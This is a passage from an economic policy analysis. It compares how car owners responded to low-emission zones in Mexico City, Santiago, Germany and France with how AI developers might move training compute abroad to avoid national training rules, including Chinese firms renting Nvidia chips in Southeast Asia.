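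A badly designed rule can push people towards dirtier cars. In 1989 Mexico City introduced *Hoy No Circula* (roughly, "not driving today"), which banned each car from the road on one weekday a week, from 5 am to 10 pm, depending on the last digit of its number plate. The rule treated clean and dirty cars alike, so owners gained no extra driving days by switching to a cleaner car. They could drive every day if they bought a second car with a different last digit, and the cheapest second cars were old ones. According to Wolff, the economist Lucas Davis showed in 2008 that drivers had bought such cars and had also taken more taxis, which were then among the most polluting vehicles in Mexico. Pollution did not fall on weekdays, and it rose at weekends and late on weekday evenings, as driving within the city moved to hours when the rule did not apply. Davis put the cost to society at more than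 $300 million a year.

Santiago had a similar weekday ban, but in 1992 the Chilean government exempted cars with a catalytic converter, a device that turns toxic exhaust gases into less toxic ones. From 1993, new cars needed a converter to drive in Santiago. Almost no earlier model had one, so a buyer could avoid the ban by choosing a 1993 car instead of a 1992 one. *Vintage-specific driving restrictions* (Barahona, Gallego and Montero, 2019) compared the two model years in Santiago and the rest of Chile. Households in Santiago owned a much smaller fraction of cars from 1992 or earlier than households elsewhere, and prices had shifted in favour of the cleaner models.

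Barahona and colleagues also simulated different rules in a model of the car market. A uniform one-day ban left society worse off by 92% of what an ideal policy would have gained. It made old cars cheaper, which kept them on the road longer, and it reduced sales of new ones. A complete ban on cars at least 16 years old achieved 51% of the ideal gain. A low-emission zone resembles the complete ban, because drivers can't get around either one by buying a second old car.

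### What becomes of the old car

When a city driver buys a cleaner car, the effect elsewhere depends on where that car came from and where the old one went. Suppose 100 city drivers each replace a polluting car with a clean one. If they scrap the old cars, the number of polluting cars outside the city stays the same, and the leakage rate, counted in cars, is zero. If they sell them all to people in the countryside who would otherwise have had a clean car or none, there are 100 more polluting cars outside the city and the leakage rate is 100%. Measured in vehicle-kilometres, the rate could be 130% if each car covered 10,000 kilometres a year in the city and 13,000 after the sale.

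If each countryside buyer scraps a still older car, the number of polluting cars outside the zone doesn't change, and the air there may even improve. In the model of Barahona and colleagues, the drivers who will pay most for quality buy new cars and sell their used ones to drivers who will pay less, and so on until the last owner scraps the car. A zone can therefore lead to a car being scrapped several sales later, in a place that has no zone.

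If city drivers buy used clean cars from the countryside and sell their old ones there, the national fleet is as dirty as before. It gets cleaner only if people buy more new clean cars or scrap old ones sooner.

### Germany's old diesels

Wolff found that PM10 beside main roads fell by about 9% in cities with low-emission zones, relative to cities that had similar dust levels in 2005. The estimate was about 7% when he compared them with nearby cities that had not yet opened a zone, and about 5% when he widened the range of 2005 dust levels. He found no significant change away from main roads.

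These results seem to contradict the 2008 survey by the car insurer DA Direkt, in which 70% of drivers said they might drive around the zones, but that survey measured intentions. If most drivers of old cars had followed through, dust beside main roads outside the zones should have risen. Wolff estimates that it fell by 3.6%, although the margin of error runs from a fall of about 12% to a rise of about 6%. The result for Berlin is clearer. PM10 at roadside stations fell by about 15% inside its zone and 9% outside, relative to nearby cities whose zones had not yet opened, but that comparison used only eight stations in all. Many drivers may still have made detours, but any pollution the detours added was apparently smaller than the reduction from cleaner vehicles.

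Between 2008 and 2010, the number of commercial vehicles with a green sticker in Germany rose by 88%, and the number of private ones by about 5%. Wolff's introduction presents these increases as a response to living near a zone, but the figures cover the whole country, including places far from any zone. A large federal scrapping bonus in 2009 also put many new cars on the road.

Wolff's comparison of 405 counties by distance provides better evidence. The share of green-sticker vehicles rose by an extra 0.6 percentage points among private vehicles and 1.1 points among commercial ones for every 100 kilometres nearer a county was to a city with a zone. Businesses probably reacted more because they depend more on access to city centres. Wolff adjusted for income, population and state, but counties near zones may differ in other ways that also lead people to buy newer vehicles.

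Aydin, Gehrsitz and Traxler (2024), in *Greener Fleet, Cleaner Air*, had more detailed data, with monthly figures on private cars in every German county from 2007 to 2015. They compared counties where a zone reached a given stage with counties that reached it at least two years later. The first stage banned Euro 1 vehicles, the second added Euro 2 and the third Euro 3.

Each stage reduced the number of diesels it newly banned. Euro 1 diesels fell by about 15% after the first stage, Euro 2 diesels by 8.5% after the second and Euro 3 diesels by 3.3% after the third. The total number of cars did not change, and modern petrol cars mostly replaced the diesels. Old diesels were already rare, so these percentages amount to few vehicles. In the counties that introduced it, the first stage removed Euro 1 diesels equal to 0.10% of the 1.39 million cars there and Euro 2 diesels equal to 0.28%, or about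 5,300 cars in total. The same calculation gives 25,600 cars for the second stage and 18,000 for the third.

The total is just under 50,000 old diesels, which Aydin and colleagues call an upper bound. They calculate that Wolff's method would have produced an estimate of about 100,000 additional clean cars in the same counties.

They argue that these replacements were the main reason for the cleaner air, because a Euro 1 diesel emits about 50 times as much PM10 from its exhaust as a Euro 4 petrol car. Their own numbers make this doubtful. They estimate that the second stage reduced PM10 inside the zones by about 4%, with a wide margin of error. Based on their fleet shares and emission figures, the diesels that disappeared at that stage had produced roughly 3% of private cars' exhaust PM10. In the studies Wolff collected, exhaust from all vehicles makes up at most 55% of the PM10 beside busy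 roads, so the replacements would have reduced it by less than 2%. The rest of the reduction could have come from cleaner lorries and vans, which the registration data leave out, or from owners who kept their old cars but stopped driving them into the zone.

Aydin and colleagues also found about 2% less traffic inside the zones after each of the first two stages, but the evidence is weak. When they added cities without zones to the comparison, the fall after the second stage disappeared. They estimated slightly more traffic outside the zones, as in Madrid, but none of the increases is statistically distinguishable from zero.

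### France's fast-changing fleet

The French vehicle register records where each car's owner lives, when the car changes hands and its odometer reading at each technical inspection. *The Impact of Low Emission Zones on Vehicles Fleet* (Garson, Malgouyres and colleagues, 2026) uses these records to compare nine cities whose zones began to restrict cars between 2021 and 2023, including Lyon, Marseille and Strasbourg, with 26 other large cities that had no zone for cars by 2024. INSEE, the national statistics office, published the study in August 2026. A "city" here includes its suburbs, so the results cover many people who live outside the zone itself.

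The main analysis excludes Paris because it is much larger than the other cities and its zone began in 2017. When Paris was added as a check, the fleet trends in the two groups were no longer parallel before the zones opened.

France sorts vehicles with Crit'Air stickers. Electric cars get an E, petrol cars from 2011 onwards a 1, and diesels from 2011 onwards a 2. Diesels from 2006 to 2010 get a 3, those from 2001 to 2005 a 4, and those from 1997 to 2000 a 5. Older cars get no sticker. Cities first banned the oldest cars and planned to ban further classes in later years.

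Few drivers paid a fine. The penalty was €68 for a car, and many cities began with a period in which officers explained the rule but fined nobody. In 2019, the peak year, police issued at most 12,600 fines under zone rules in the whole country (the paper also gives 10,900), or about one in 2,000 traffic fines. By 2024 the number had fallen to 2,300. Even so, the number of cars without a sticker fell by about 26% relative to the comparison cities in the year a zone began.

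Garson and colleagues then estimated how the fleet would have changed without the zones. Their figures run from three years before each zone began to two years after:

| Crit'Air class | Actual change | Estimated change without zones | Effect of zones, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| E and 1 | +88.4% | +82.6% | +5.8 |
| 2 | −4.3% | +2.8% | −7.1 |
| 3 | −34.5% | −30.0% | −4.5 |
| 4 | −53.6% | −48.1% | −5.5 |
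| 5 and no sticker | −64.1% | not given | not significant |

The number of cars in the cleanest classes nearly doubled in five years, but most of that increase would have happened anyway as people replaced ageing vehicles. The zones account for 5.8 points of it, which is about 48,000 cars, or roughly 3% more clean cars than there would otherwise have been. They also explain about an eighth of the decline in class 3 and a tenth of the decline in class 4. They had no clear effect on the very oldest cars, perhaps because some are exempt collectors' cars and others are rarely driven.

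Garson and colleagues found no significant change in how far residents drove or how many commuted by car, and the total number of cars fell by only about 1%. Nitrogen oxide emissions from residents' cars still fell by 7% by the second year, and their emissions of fine particles and carbon dioxide fell by about 2%.

These emissions are calculated from each car's mileage and the typical emissions for its fuel and Euro standard, not measured in the air. They include driving anywhere, so a Lyon resident's switch to a cleaner car also reduces the emissions counted for weekend trips to the country. But they exclude the old car's emissions if its new driver lives outside the city. Some local authorities also subsidised cleaner vehicles, and the study cannot separate the effect of the subsidies from that of the bans.

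Residents mainly changed which cars they bought. After two years, they were buying 14–24% fewer used cars in classes 3 and 4 from sellers outside the city, and 11–12% more in the cleanest classes. Scrapping rose by 6–8% at first, almost entirely among the oldest cars, and then returned to normal. Most people apparently waited until they needed another car and then chose a cleaner one, as would be expected given the cost of upgrading.

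A general shift in taste towards newer cars could produce a similar pattern, so Garson and colleagues looked at the borders between sticker classes. A diesel from December 2010 gets a 3 and one from January 2011 gets a 2, though the two may be almost identical. Among fairly recent cars, used purchases in cities with zones were 10–12% higher for model years just on the cleaner side of such a border. Neighbouring model years with the same sticker showed no consistent difference. In Clermont-Ferrand and Saint-Étienne, whose zones restricted only vans, the mix of cars people bought changed much less. Both checks suggest that the zones changed people's choices.

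The effect varied considerably between cities. Neither Marseille, whose zone covers 15% of the population, nor Nice, whose zone covered 8%, showed a clear change in used-car purchases. The zones' small size may explain this, but Reims responded strongly with a zone covering only 9%. Richer municipalities changed less than others, partly because their residents already had cleaner cars.

### Buying before the ban

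The largest effect in the French table is on class 2, which consists mainly of fairly new diesels. None of the nine cities had yet banned these cars, but buyers seem to have anticipated bans. Strasbourg planned to ban them from 2027 and Lyon from 2028, and a car bought in 2022 would probably still be on the road by then.

Buyers also reacted before the zones opened. A 2019 law required eleven cities to create one, and purchases of clean used cars in the nine cities studied were already rising a year before the restrictions began. Garson and colleagues repeated their analysis with 2019 as the starting date for all cities. The cities covered by the law had followed the same trends as the others until 2018 and then diverged, which suggests that buyers were responding to the announcement. Owners of old cars, however, mostly kept them until a ban took effect, since they lost nothing by waiting.

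Announcing a zone may prompt residents to upgrade their cars even if the zone is not introduced. The Bavarian city of Regensburg planned one for spring 2008 but kept postponing it, and still had none when Wolff collected his data. Yet its share of green-sticker cars grew unusually fast for a city at its distance from the nearest zone. Wolff thinks residents had probably upgraded in advance.

Garson and colleagues measured changes from the third year before each zone opened. A baseline of the year before opening would have included some of the zone's effect, because people had already begun to respond. Studies of compute leakage could have the same problem, since a data centre is a longer commitment than a car and a developer would presumably consider rules that governments have only announced. A study that started counting when a training rule took effect could miss developers who had already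 chosen another country.

Buyers plan for future restrictions only if they expect the rule to last. In 2025 the French National Assembly voted to make the zones optional, but the repeal had not taken effect when the INSEE study appeared. Nice withdrew its zone in April 2025, and Marseille and Rouen dropped planned bans on further classes of vehicle.

### Where the old cars went

To trace the used cars, Garson and colleagues used a gravity model, a standard tool for studying trade. The name comes from the observation that trade between two places tends to grow with their size and shrink with distance, much like gravitational attraction. Their version estimates the number of used cars in each Crit'Air class sold from place *i* to place *j* in a given year:

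expected sales = exp(β₁ · *zone at i* + β₂ · *zone at j* + other terms).

The other terms include a constant for each pair of places, which accounts for the distance between them and any other lasting connection. They also include the size of each local fleet and the changes common to all places in a year. After these adjustments, the two coefficients measure how sales between, say, Lyon and a rural district changed once Lyon had a zone. β₁ measures the effect on cars leaving a city with a zone, and β₂ the effect on cars entering it.

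Cities with zones sold about 15% more class 4 cars, which are old diesels, to other places and bought about 17% fewer from them. For the cleanest cars, about 11% fewer left and 5% more entered. The class 4 figures are e^0.139 − 1 and e^−0.188 − 1, because the coefficients β₁ (0.139) and β₂ (−0.188) are exponents in the model. The paper's note gives 14% and 19%, which treats the coefficients themselves as percentage changes.

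The old diesels did not visibly end up in the comparison cities, which also took in about 5% fewer class 4 cars from 2022 onwards. Residents may have been preparing for the zones that 14 of those 26 cities opened in 2025, or tastes may have changed in all large cities. Displaced cars do not seem to have biased the comparison in the zones' favour, and the study more likely understates the zones' effect.

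Areas next to a zone also took in about 5% fewer class 4 cars, probably because many people there commute into the city. Garson and colleagues conclude that the cars likely went to less densely populated places. They inferred this by elimination and did not count the cars arriving there. If they are right, fewer people breathe the fumes, but the sales alone do not make the national fleet cleaner.

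In Germany, too, Aydin and colleagues found no build-up of old diesels in counties within 100 kilometres of a county with a zone, with a few small exceptions. After the first two stages, the share of Euro 1 and Euro 2 diesels in those counties fell. Their data record how many cars of each type a county has but don't track individual cars, so the missing diesels may have been scrapped or moved to a more distant county or another country.

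Santiago reformed its driving restrictions again in 2017. From 2018, cars from 2011 or earlier could not be driven one day a week, while newer cars were exempt. *On the geography of vintage-specific restrictions* (Fardella, Barahona and colleagues, 2023) found that the reform caused a sizeable fraction of the restricted cars to leave the city. Similar fractions went to the municipalities around Santiago and to more distant ones.

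That surprised them, because an old car should be worth more to somebody who never drives into the capital, and incomes in the two areas are similar. They attribute the pattern to transaction costs, the trouble and expense of selling a car far away. Another reason may be that the rule was mild. Somebody living just outside Santiago could still drive an old car into the city on most days, whereas a French or German ban makes such a car useless for commuting into the zone.

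Old cars that stay nearby could bring pollution back into the city. As restricted cars become cheaper, people on the outskirts who used to take the bus may buy one and drive in. To test this, Fardella and colleagues modelled a stricter rule than the real one, under which cars would lose their exemption at six years old. They chose this rule partly because it made such leakage more likely, and still found none severe enough to undo the policy's benefits. This result doesn't rule out a partial loss of those benefits, and Garson and colleagues interpret the Santiago study as showing one.

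None of these studies gives a leakage rate for resale. A 15% rise in the number of old diesels leaving a city doesn't show how far their new owners drive them or whether each one replaced an even older vehicle. The French register contains odometer readings as well as sales, so researchers could at least calculate how far the resold cars were driven after the sale.

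## How AI training can move and what keeps it in place

A driver can take a detour on the day a low-emission zone opens, because the other roads already exist. A developer that wants to train a large model in another country needs a data centre there with enough electricity and thousands of suitable chips available. The developer can rent that capacity, build it, ship its own chips there, or move the whole company.

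| Way of moving | Time | Main cost | What the destination must already have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent computers abroad for one run | Days or weeks if a cluster is free | Rent, and time lost while setting up | A finished cluster that is large enough and free |
| Build the next data centre abroad | About two to three and a half years | Some $38 billion per gigawatt | Land, permits and a power supply |
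| Ship or resell chips | A few months | Lost use of the chips | An empty data centre with power and cooling |
| Move the company | Months for the legal seat, probably years for the staff | Losing people who won't go | AI engineers, or visas for the existing ones |

The times for renting, shipping and moving a company are rough estimates. There is better evidence on building.

### What each move involves

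Sending the data abroad is the easy part of renting. At an assumed four bytes per token, 10 trillion tokens of training text would fill about 40 terabytes, which a 100-gigabit-per-second connection could carry in under an hour. A half-trained language model is usually smaller than its training text, so a developer could also move a run partway through. Image and video collections are much larger, and Schmid and colleagues warn that moving big datasets can be slow and expensive.

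Finding the machines is harder. In *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins examined the cloud regions of six large providers in October 2023. A cloud region is a group of linked data centres that customers can choose to rent from. Graphics processors, the chips most used for AI, were available in 101 of the 187 regions, across 30 countries. The researchers left out Google's own AI chips and could not count the chips in each region. People in the field told them that some regions have so few that customers can only train models of limited size there in a reasonable time.

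There are also few companies to rent from. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks chips and data centres. Several of them rent out computers in many countries, so they could move a customer's run abroad without losing the customer. But developers have to plan large runs and book the machines well ahead. For this reason, the European Commission expects them to estimate a large run's compute before starting, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*.

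A developer that can't find one big cluster may be able to combine smaller ones. In data parallelism, each cluster trains a copy of the model on its own share of the data, and the clusters regularly synchronise their copies. Schmid and colleagues report that developers increasingly do this across distant sites, although slow connections between the sites remain a problem. If the method keeps improving, renting clusters abroad will require less preparation.

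Building abroad takes far more money. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a data centre costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment. Servers and networks account for $26 billion of this, and land, buildings and utility works for the other $12 billion. About two thirds of the investment is therefore in equipment that a developer could, in principle, move by air.

Moving chips that are already running means losing revenue while they are off. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, estimates that a new 100-megawatt AI data centre earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. If dismantling, transport and installation took two months, which is optimistic, the lost revenue would be almost $400 million. Epoch AI normally allows 150 days between a finished roof and a working data centre, for fitting out the interior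 and installing racks and networks. Redirecting chips before delivery is much cheaper, and they typically arrive near the end of construction.

A company can move its legal seat abroad without moving its chips, and its engineers can start and monitor a training run in another country from their desks. Relocating the company would therefore mainly help against a rule that applies to companies from a particular country. The main difficulty in relocating is staff. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that staff and chips were the largest expenses for models such as GPT-4 and Gemini, at tens of millions of dollars each. Losing a few of the best researchers in a move could cost the company more than their salaries.

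### Where the large clusters are

The United States had about three quarters of the world's AI cluster performance in May 2025, and China had 15%, according to Epoch AI. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the European Union's share of AI compute below 5%. Europe's large, publicly reported AI data centres combined appear to have less computing power than Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses.

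Epoch AI now lists 99 AI data centres, whose computing equipment can together draw 15.7 gigawatts. The five largest are all American. Colossus 2 in Memphis is the largest at 1,246 megawatts, New Carlisle is second at 1,037, and a site in Atlanta is fifth at 636. The list covers only about 46% of the world's AI compute and consists mostly of American sites, so the number of sites in each country is a poor measure of its share of that compute. The gap between the largest sites is more informative, with Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia having 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

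That page also reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If this continues, a country that takes two years to copy today's largest cluster will finish when the largest is about ten times the size. Its cluster could host many useful training runs, but probably not the largest.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large data centre takes about 22 months to go from approval to running its first chips in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Reaching full capacity takes about another year. The estimates leave out the search for land and the early permits, and they are less certain outside the United States, where there are fewer projects to compare. The Emirati figure does not account for the war with Iran, which could add six months or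 a year.

The very large sites that Epoch AI tracks take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026). Even the 12 months planned for Colossus 2 to reach a gigawatt, as Quartz (2026) reported, is a long wait for a developer that wants to start a training run next month.

### Moving jobs and moving investment

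In a study for the Umweltbundesamt completed in December 2024, Schmid and colleagues estimated how much AI computing could move between existing data centres. They found no measurements, so they assumed that 60% of training and 40% of inference could move in 2024, and that these shares would fall to 50% and 35% by 2028 as datasets grow and more applications need quick answers. Training is easier to move because nobody is waiting for an immediate reply.

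A job can move only if another data centre has room for it. Experts told Schmid and colleagues that AI chips were in use at least 80% of the time, so they assumed that 20% of capacity was free in both years. Their estimate is then

shiftable electricity = AI's total electricity × the smaller of (movable share, free share).

For 2024 they assumed that training and inference each used half of AI's electricity, which makes the movable share 50%. The free share is smaller, so the limit was 20% of 43 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 8.6 TWh. For 2028 it is 20% of 304 TWh, or 60.8 TWh. (They give the movable electricity in 2028 as 138.3 TWh, but their own shares imply about 120. The limit is the same either way.)

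This limit is probably too high for large training runs. Some of the 20% is chips under maintenance, and the rest is spread across many sites and hours of the day. A run that needs 50,000 chips for a month can't use 500 free chips in each of a hundred data centres, at least with today's methods.

How much training could leave also depends on which country makes the rule. Schmid and colleagues assume that training will use 30% of AI's electricity in 2028 and that half of it, or 15% of the total, will be movable. On their figures, Germany would have about 1.9 TWh of movable training, and other countries would have 58 TWh of free capacity. If the United States still has three quarters of the world's AI compute, it will have about 34 TWh of movable training, while the rest of the world will have only 15 TWh free. Existing data centres abroad could therefore take all of Germany's movable training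 but less than half of America's. Low-emission zones differ in a similar way, since drivers can bypass Ilsfeld much more easily than Berlin.

Schmid and colleagues also estimated that the rise in the EU carbon price between 2018 and 2021 increased the electricity costs of German data centres by 11% in 2022, or about €220 million out of €2 billion. They call this an upper bound, because the carbon price rose steeply in those years and Germany generated much of its electricity from coal and gas. Electricity makes up at most a third of what a data centre costs to own and run, so the increase was below 4% of the total. Buying the same electricity at American prices would have cost about €0.75 billion, a saving nearly six times as large as the increase from the carbon price.

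Schmid and colleagues expect carbon prices to cause only moderate leakage. Capacity is scarce, so customers take whatever is available. AI companies care more about growing quickly than about small savings, and can pass some costs on to their customers. Data-protection law and the companies' own climate targets should also limit leakage. One expert told Schmid and colleagues that even the European energy crisis of 2022–23 had not driven much colocation business, in which customers rent space in a shared data centre, out of Europe. In other industries, according to an OECD analysis they cite, leakage through trade offsets about 13% of domestic emission cuts.

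Some of these reasons don't apply to a strict training rule. A company can pass a slightly higher electricity bill on to its customers, but not a ban. Its hurry to grow might even become a reason to leave, because a developer that ignores an 11% rise in its electricity bill could well go abroad to avoid a six-month wait for a licence.

Spare capacity abroad would make leaving easier. Schmid and colleagues warn that if companies build too many data centres, users may run their models wherever operating costs are lowest. A developer avoiding a training rule could then rent a large cluster at short notice, much as a driver avoiding a low-emission zone can take an empty road. In 2024, Schmid and colleagues thought such a surplus was more than a couple of years away. Chips were still scarce in mid-2026, when a Wall Street analyst told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that anyone with the electricity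 to run a chip would find demand for it, however much the electricity cost.

### What holds training in place

The wait for electricity is usually the biggest obstacle to building somewhere new. In North America, large transformers take more than two years to be delivered, and sometimes five, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Many developers therefore generate power on site with gas turbines. Among the American projects in the researchers' data, those that relied on such power opened after 13 months on average, compared with 25 months for those that relied on the grid. But GE Vernova, one of the largest turbine manufacturers, has sold out through 2028.

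Few countries could host the whole industry. Thirty gigawatts of AI data centres would take up about 25% of Japan's generating capacity, 50% of France's and 90% of the United Kingdom's, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Any of these countries could still power a few gigawatt sites, enough for some very large training runs.

Permitting varies between countries as much as power supply does. OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, got its first permit for gas turbines within two weeks of applying, while authorities in Singapore, Ireland and the Netherlands have at times stopped or restricted new data centres. A country with no rules on AI training may therefore still be a poor destination. Developers also choose between countries for reasons unrelated to AI rules. Some are reportedly choosing Belgium over Germany because the German grid is so congested, and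 an observer could mistake this for an attempt to escape AI regulation.

Cheap labour and land do little to attract data centres, because computing equipment makes up about 80% of the upfront cost and has a similar price everywhere. Chip supply matters more. American export controls limit which chips Chinese data centres can buy, so a developer that wanted to train in China would have to use the chips available there.

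Security concerns can also keep a developer at home. Anyone who copies the model weights has the model, so a company must trust the people who run the foreign data centre and the government with power over them. Physical danger matters too. After the war with Iran began, war insurance in the Gulf rose to about $5 million for $100 million of cover, by one estimate that Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite. In their model, a prolonged war would move the Emirates from first to sixth among ten countries competing for data centres.

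Laws on exporting data restrict some kinds of AI training more than others. By early 2023, according to Schmid and colleagues, 40 countries had nearly 100 measures that required companies to keep certain data at home, and more than two thirds of these also restricted sending it abroad. A hospital's records may have to stay in the country, but a developer using text from the public web can usually keep a copy anywhere.

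A working data centre is a strong reason to stay, since the building and grid connection are already paid for. This reason weakens only slightly when the chips need replacing, every three to six years, because the old site still has power and new chips can be running there sooner than on an empty site abroad.

### The cost of complying and the cost of delay

Suppose a developer plans to train models with 10²⁶ FLOP each, and its home country starts requiring safety tests and documentation. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimates the cost of such a rule, based on an early draft of the AI Act. For a model of this size, extra testing by the company's own staff would cost about €644,000, outside evaluation €410,000, and documentation and quality management €360,000. The total is about €1.4 million, or 0.07% of the investment needed to develop the model.

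| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Complying, per model | €1.4 million, about $1.6 million | The Future Society; assumed rate of $1.10 per euro |
| Size of the data centre | 100 megawatts | Example used by Phillips-Robins and colleagues |
| Loss if it opens three months late | $178 million | Phillips-Robins and colleagues |
| Loss if it opens a year late | $550 million | Phillips-Robins and colleagues |
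| Models trained there | Four a year for 12 years | Assumption |

A 100-megawatt data centre would finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 16 days. This assumes that its chips run at 30% of their theoretical speed and that it has as much computing power per megawatt as the data centre in Abilene, which is equivalent to about 1,240 of Nvidia's H100 chips according to Epoch AI's figures.

Complying for one model costs about $1.6 million, as much as 19 hours of delay, since opening three months late costs about $2 million a day. Renting abroad for a single run doesn't help either. If setting up the foreign machines takes one extra week, the developer loses roughly $46 million in rent on a cluster this size to save $1.6 million. For a driver, avoiding the rules is cheaper than complying, since a detour around a small zone costs about €1.30 and a cleaner car about €1,100.

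The comparison is less one-sided for a new data centre that will train many models. Complying for all 48 models would cost about $75 million, less than half the loss from a three-month delay. At $3.7 million per model, the total would equal that loss, and at ten times The Future Society's estimate it would exceed the loss from a full year's delay. Delay is more expensive at larger sites, while the cost of testing and paperwork grows slowly with model size.

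The Future Society wanted stricter rules, so it had a reason to show that they would cost little. Its figure leaves out the cost of changing or delaying a model that fails its tests. If a rule left installed chips idle for three months while officials considered an application, the loss could approach $600 million at the rental value above, unless the developer used the chips for something else. Moving training abroad could then save money, provided the rule depended on where the training took place.

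Delay discourages a developer from moving only if the foreign site would open later than the one at home. A developer with a half-built data centre in Texas would lose time by starting again elsewhere, but one choosing between empty fields in Germany and Texas would gain about 18 months by picking Texas, regardless of either government's AI policy. Training rules are therefore most likely to influence where developers build when they have not yet started construction and the countries they are considering offer similar building times.

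### Chips and used cars

Chip resale looks a little like the used-car market. In the census by Lehdonvirta and colleagues, nine cloud regions offered the H100, then Nvidia's newest flagship, and eight of them were in the United States. Of the 30 countries with graphics processors, 13 had only the V100, a model from 2017. The census recorded where chips were, not who had owned them before, so it doesn't show whether old chips had moved from rich countries to poorer ones, as old diesels leave cities. The providers could have bought the V100s new, and Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest that new chips may reach the American market first.

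A training rule gives chip owners much less reason to sell than a low-emission zone gives owners of old diesels. An old diesel is of little use to someone who has to drive into a city that bans it. A chip barred from training a particular model at home can still run finished models there or train others that comply. Its owner would sell only if foreign buyers offered more than the chip could earn from these uses.

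A used AI chip also needs more specialised infrastructure than a used car. Today's most powerful chips work in racks with special cooling and fast connections, which a data centre built for older equipment may not support. Where electricity is scarce, an old chip also uses power that could run more calculations on a new one. Resale could still supply developers in countries that can't buy new chips, or those with spare power and little money. To measure how much training resale displaces, researchers would need to track chips between owners and learn what each buyer used them for, much as the French vehicle register tracks cars and their mileage.

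## Cases in which computing moved after a restriction

Computing has moved abroad after several government restrictions, but governments imposed them to hold back a rival, save electricity or protect privacy, not to make AI training safer. The best-known recent case is that of Chinese companies, which train models abroad because the United States limits the chips they can buy at home.

### Chinese companies and American chips

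The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of these chips, made weaker versions for Chinese customers, but the US government later restricted those too. Chinese companies could buy the A800 and H800 until October 2023 and the H20 until April 2025, according to *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a 2026 estimate in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. The rules covered shipments of chips, so a Chinese company could still legally rent the same chips in Malaysia.

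*China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*, the Irish Times' reprint of a November 2025 Financial Times report, cites two people with direct knowledge who said Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in data centres across Southeast Asia. Offshore training had increased steadily since April. The companies usually leased data centres from non-Chinese owners, which let them respond within seven months, far less time than it takes to build one.

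A small training job can move abroad in days. According to Asia Times, the Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with hard drives full of training data and rented about 300 Nvidia servers. At the usual eight chips per server, they had about 2,400 chips. If these were H100s running at 30% of their theoretical speed, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would have taken more than two years, so the engineers were presumably training something much smaller.

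The H20 restriction is unlikely to explain the whole shift. The H20 has about 15% of the arithmetic power of Nvidia's H200 and is better suited to running models than to training them. Companies had a stronger reason to look abroad for training chips in October 2023, when they lost access to the H800. Some of the building began even earlier. One operator opened a Malaysian data centre for ByteDance in 2022, according to a New York Times analysis summarised in *US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia* (Faisal, 2026). Alibaba and ByteDance also use data centres in the region to serve foreign customers, which they might have done without any chip restrictions.

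The New York Times found that, by 2026, companies with partial Chinese ownership or Chinese customers had built at least 29 of the 85 large data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. In August, Caixin Global's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (2026) described Chinese cloud companies expanding in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand.

Chips abroad also seem to have contributed to Kimi K3, one of China's best models, which the start-up Moonshot AI released in July 2026. The model scored nearly as high on benchmarks as the latest systems from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). A White House official accused Moonshot of obtaining some Nvidia chips illegally and of using others remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026)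 cites a report by the technology news site The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive for the model's development.

Moonshot also looked beyond Asia, seeking to rent at least 8,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Europe, according to a CNBC report cited in Dobler's (2026) *Moonshot AI sucht laut CNBC Blackwell-Rechenleistung in Europa*. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* says the company mainly wanted to run models on them but also asked about training clusters. A company trying to escape AI safety rules would have little reason to choose Europe. Moonshot, like Alibaba and ByteDance, was looking for chips. These companies are more like drivers who cross a border to buy fuel they can't get at home than drivers who go around a low-emission zone.

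### How much of it is training

In his ChinaTalk estimate, Aqib Zakaria grouped the computing power available to Chinese companies by how they obtained it. He measured it in H100-equivalents, which convert each chip into the number of H100s with the same peak speed.

| Source of computing power | H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
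| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled foreign chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |

Rented chips make up more than a third of the 2.8 million total. The figure is very uncertain because cloud companies don't publish how much they rent to Chinese customers and Zakaria had to allow for undiscovered rentals. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range from 670,000 to 9 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* excludes rented offshore chips from its totals for China.

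Most of the rented chips are probably not training models. ChinaTalk's companion article, *A Demand-Side Analysis*, estimates that all of China's training takes about 298 million H100-equivalent hours a year. If training clusters run for four months of the year at 80% of capacity, about 128,000 chips could do all of it, an eighth of the number rented abroad. The estimate is based on what the Chinese developer DeepSeek disclosed about a model released in 2024, so it may well be too low for 2026. But it would have to be eight times too low for training to occupy all the rented chips.

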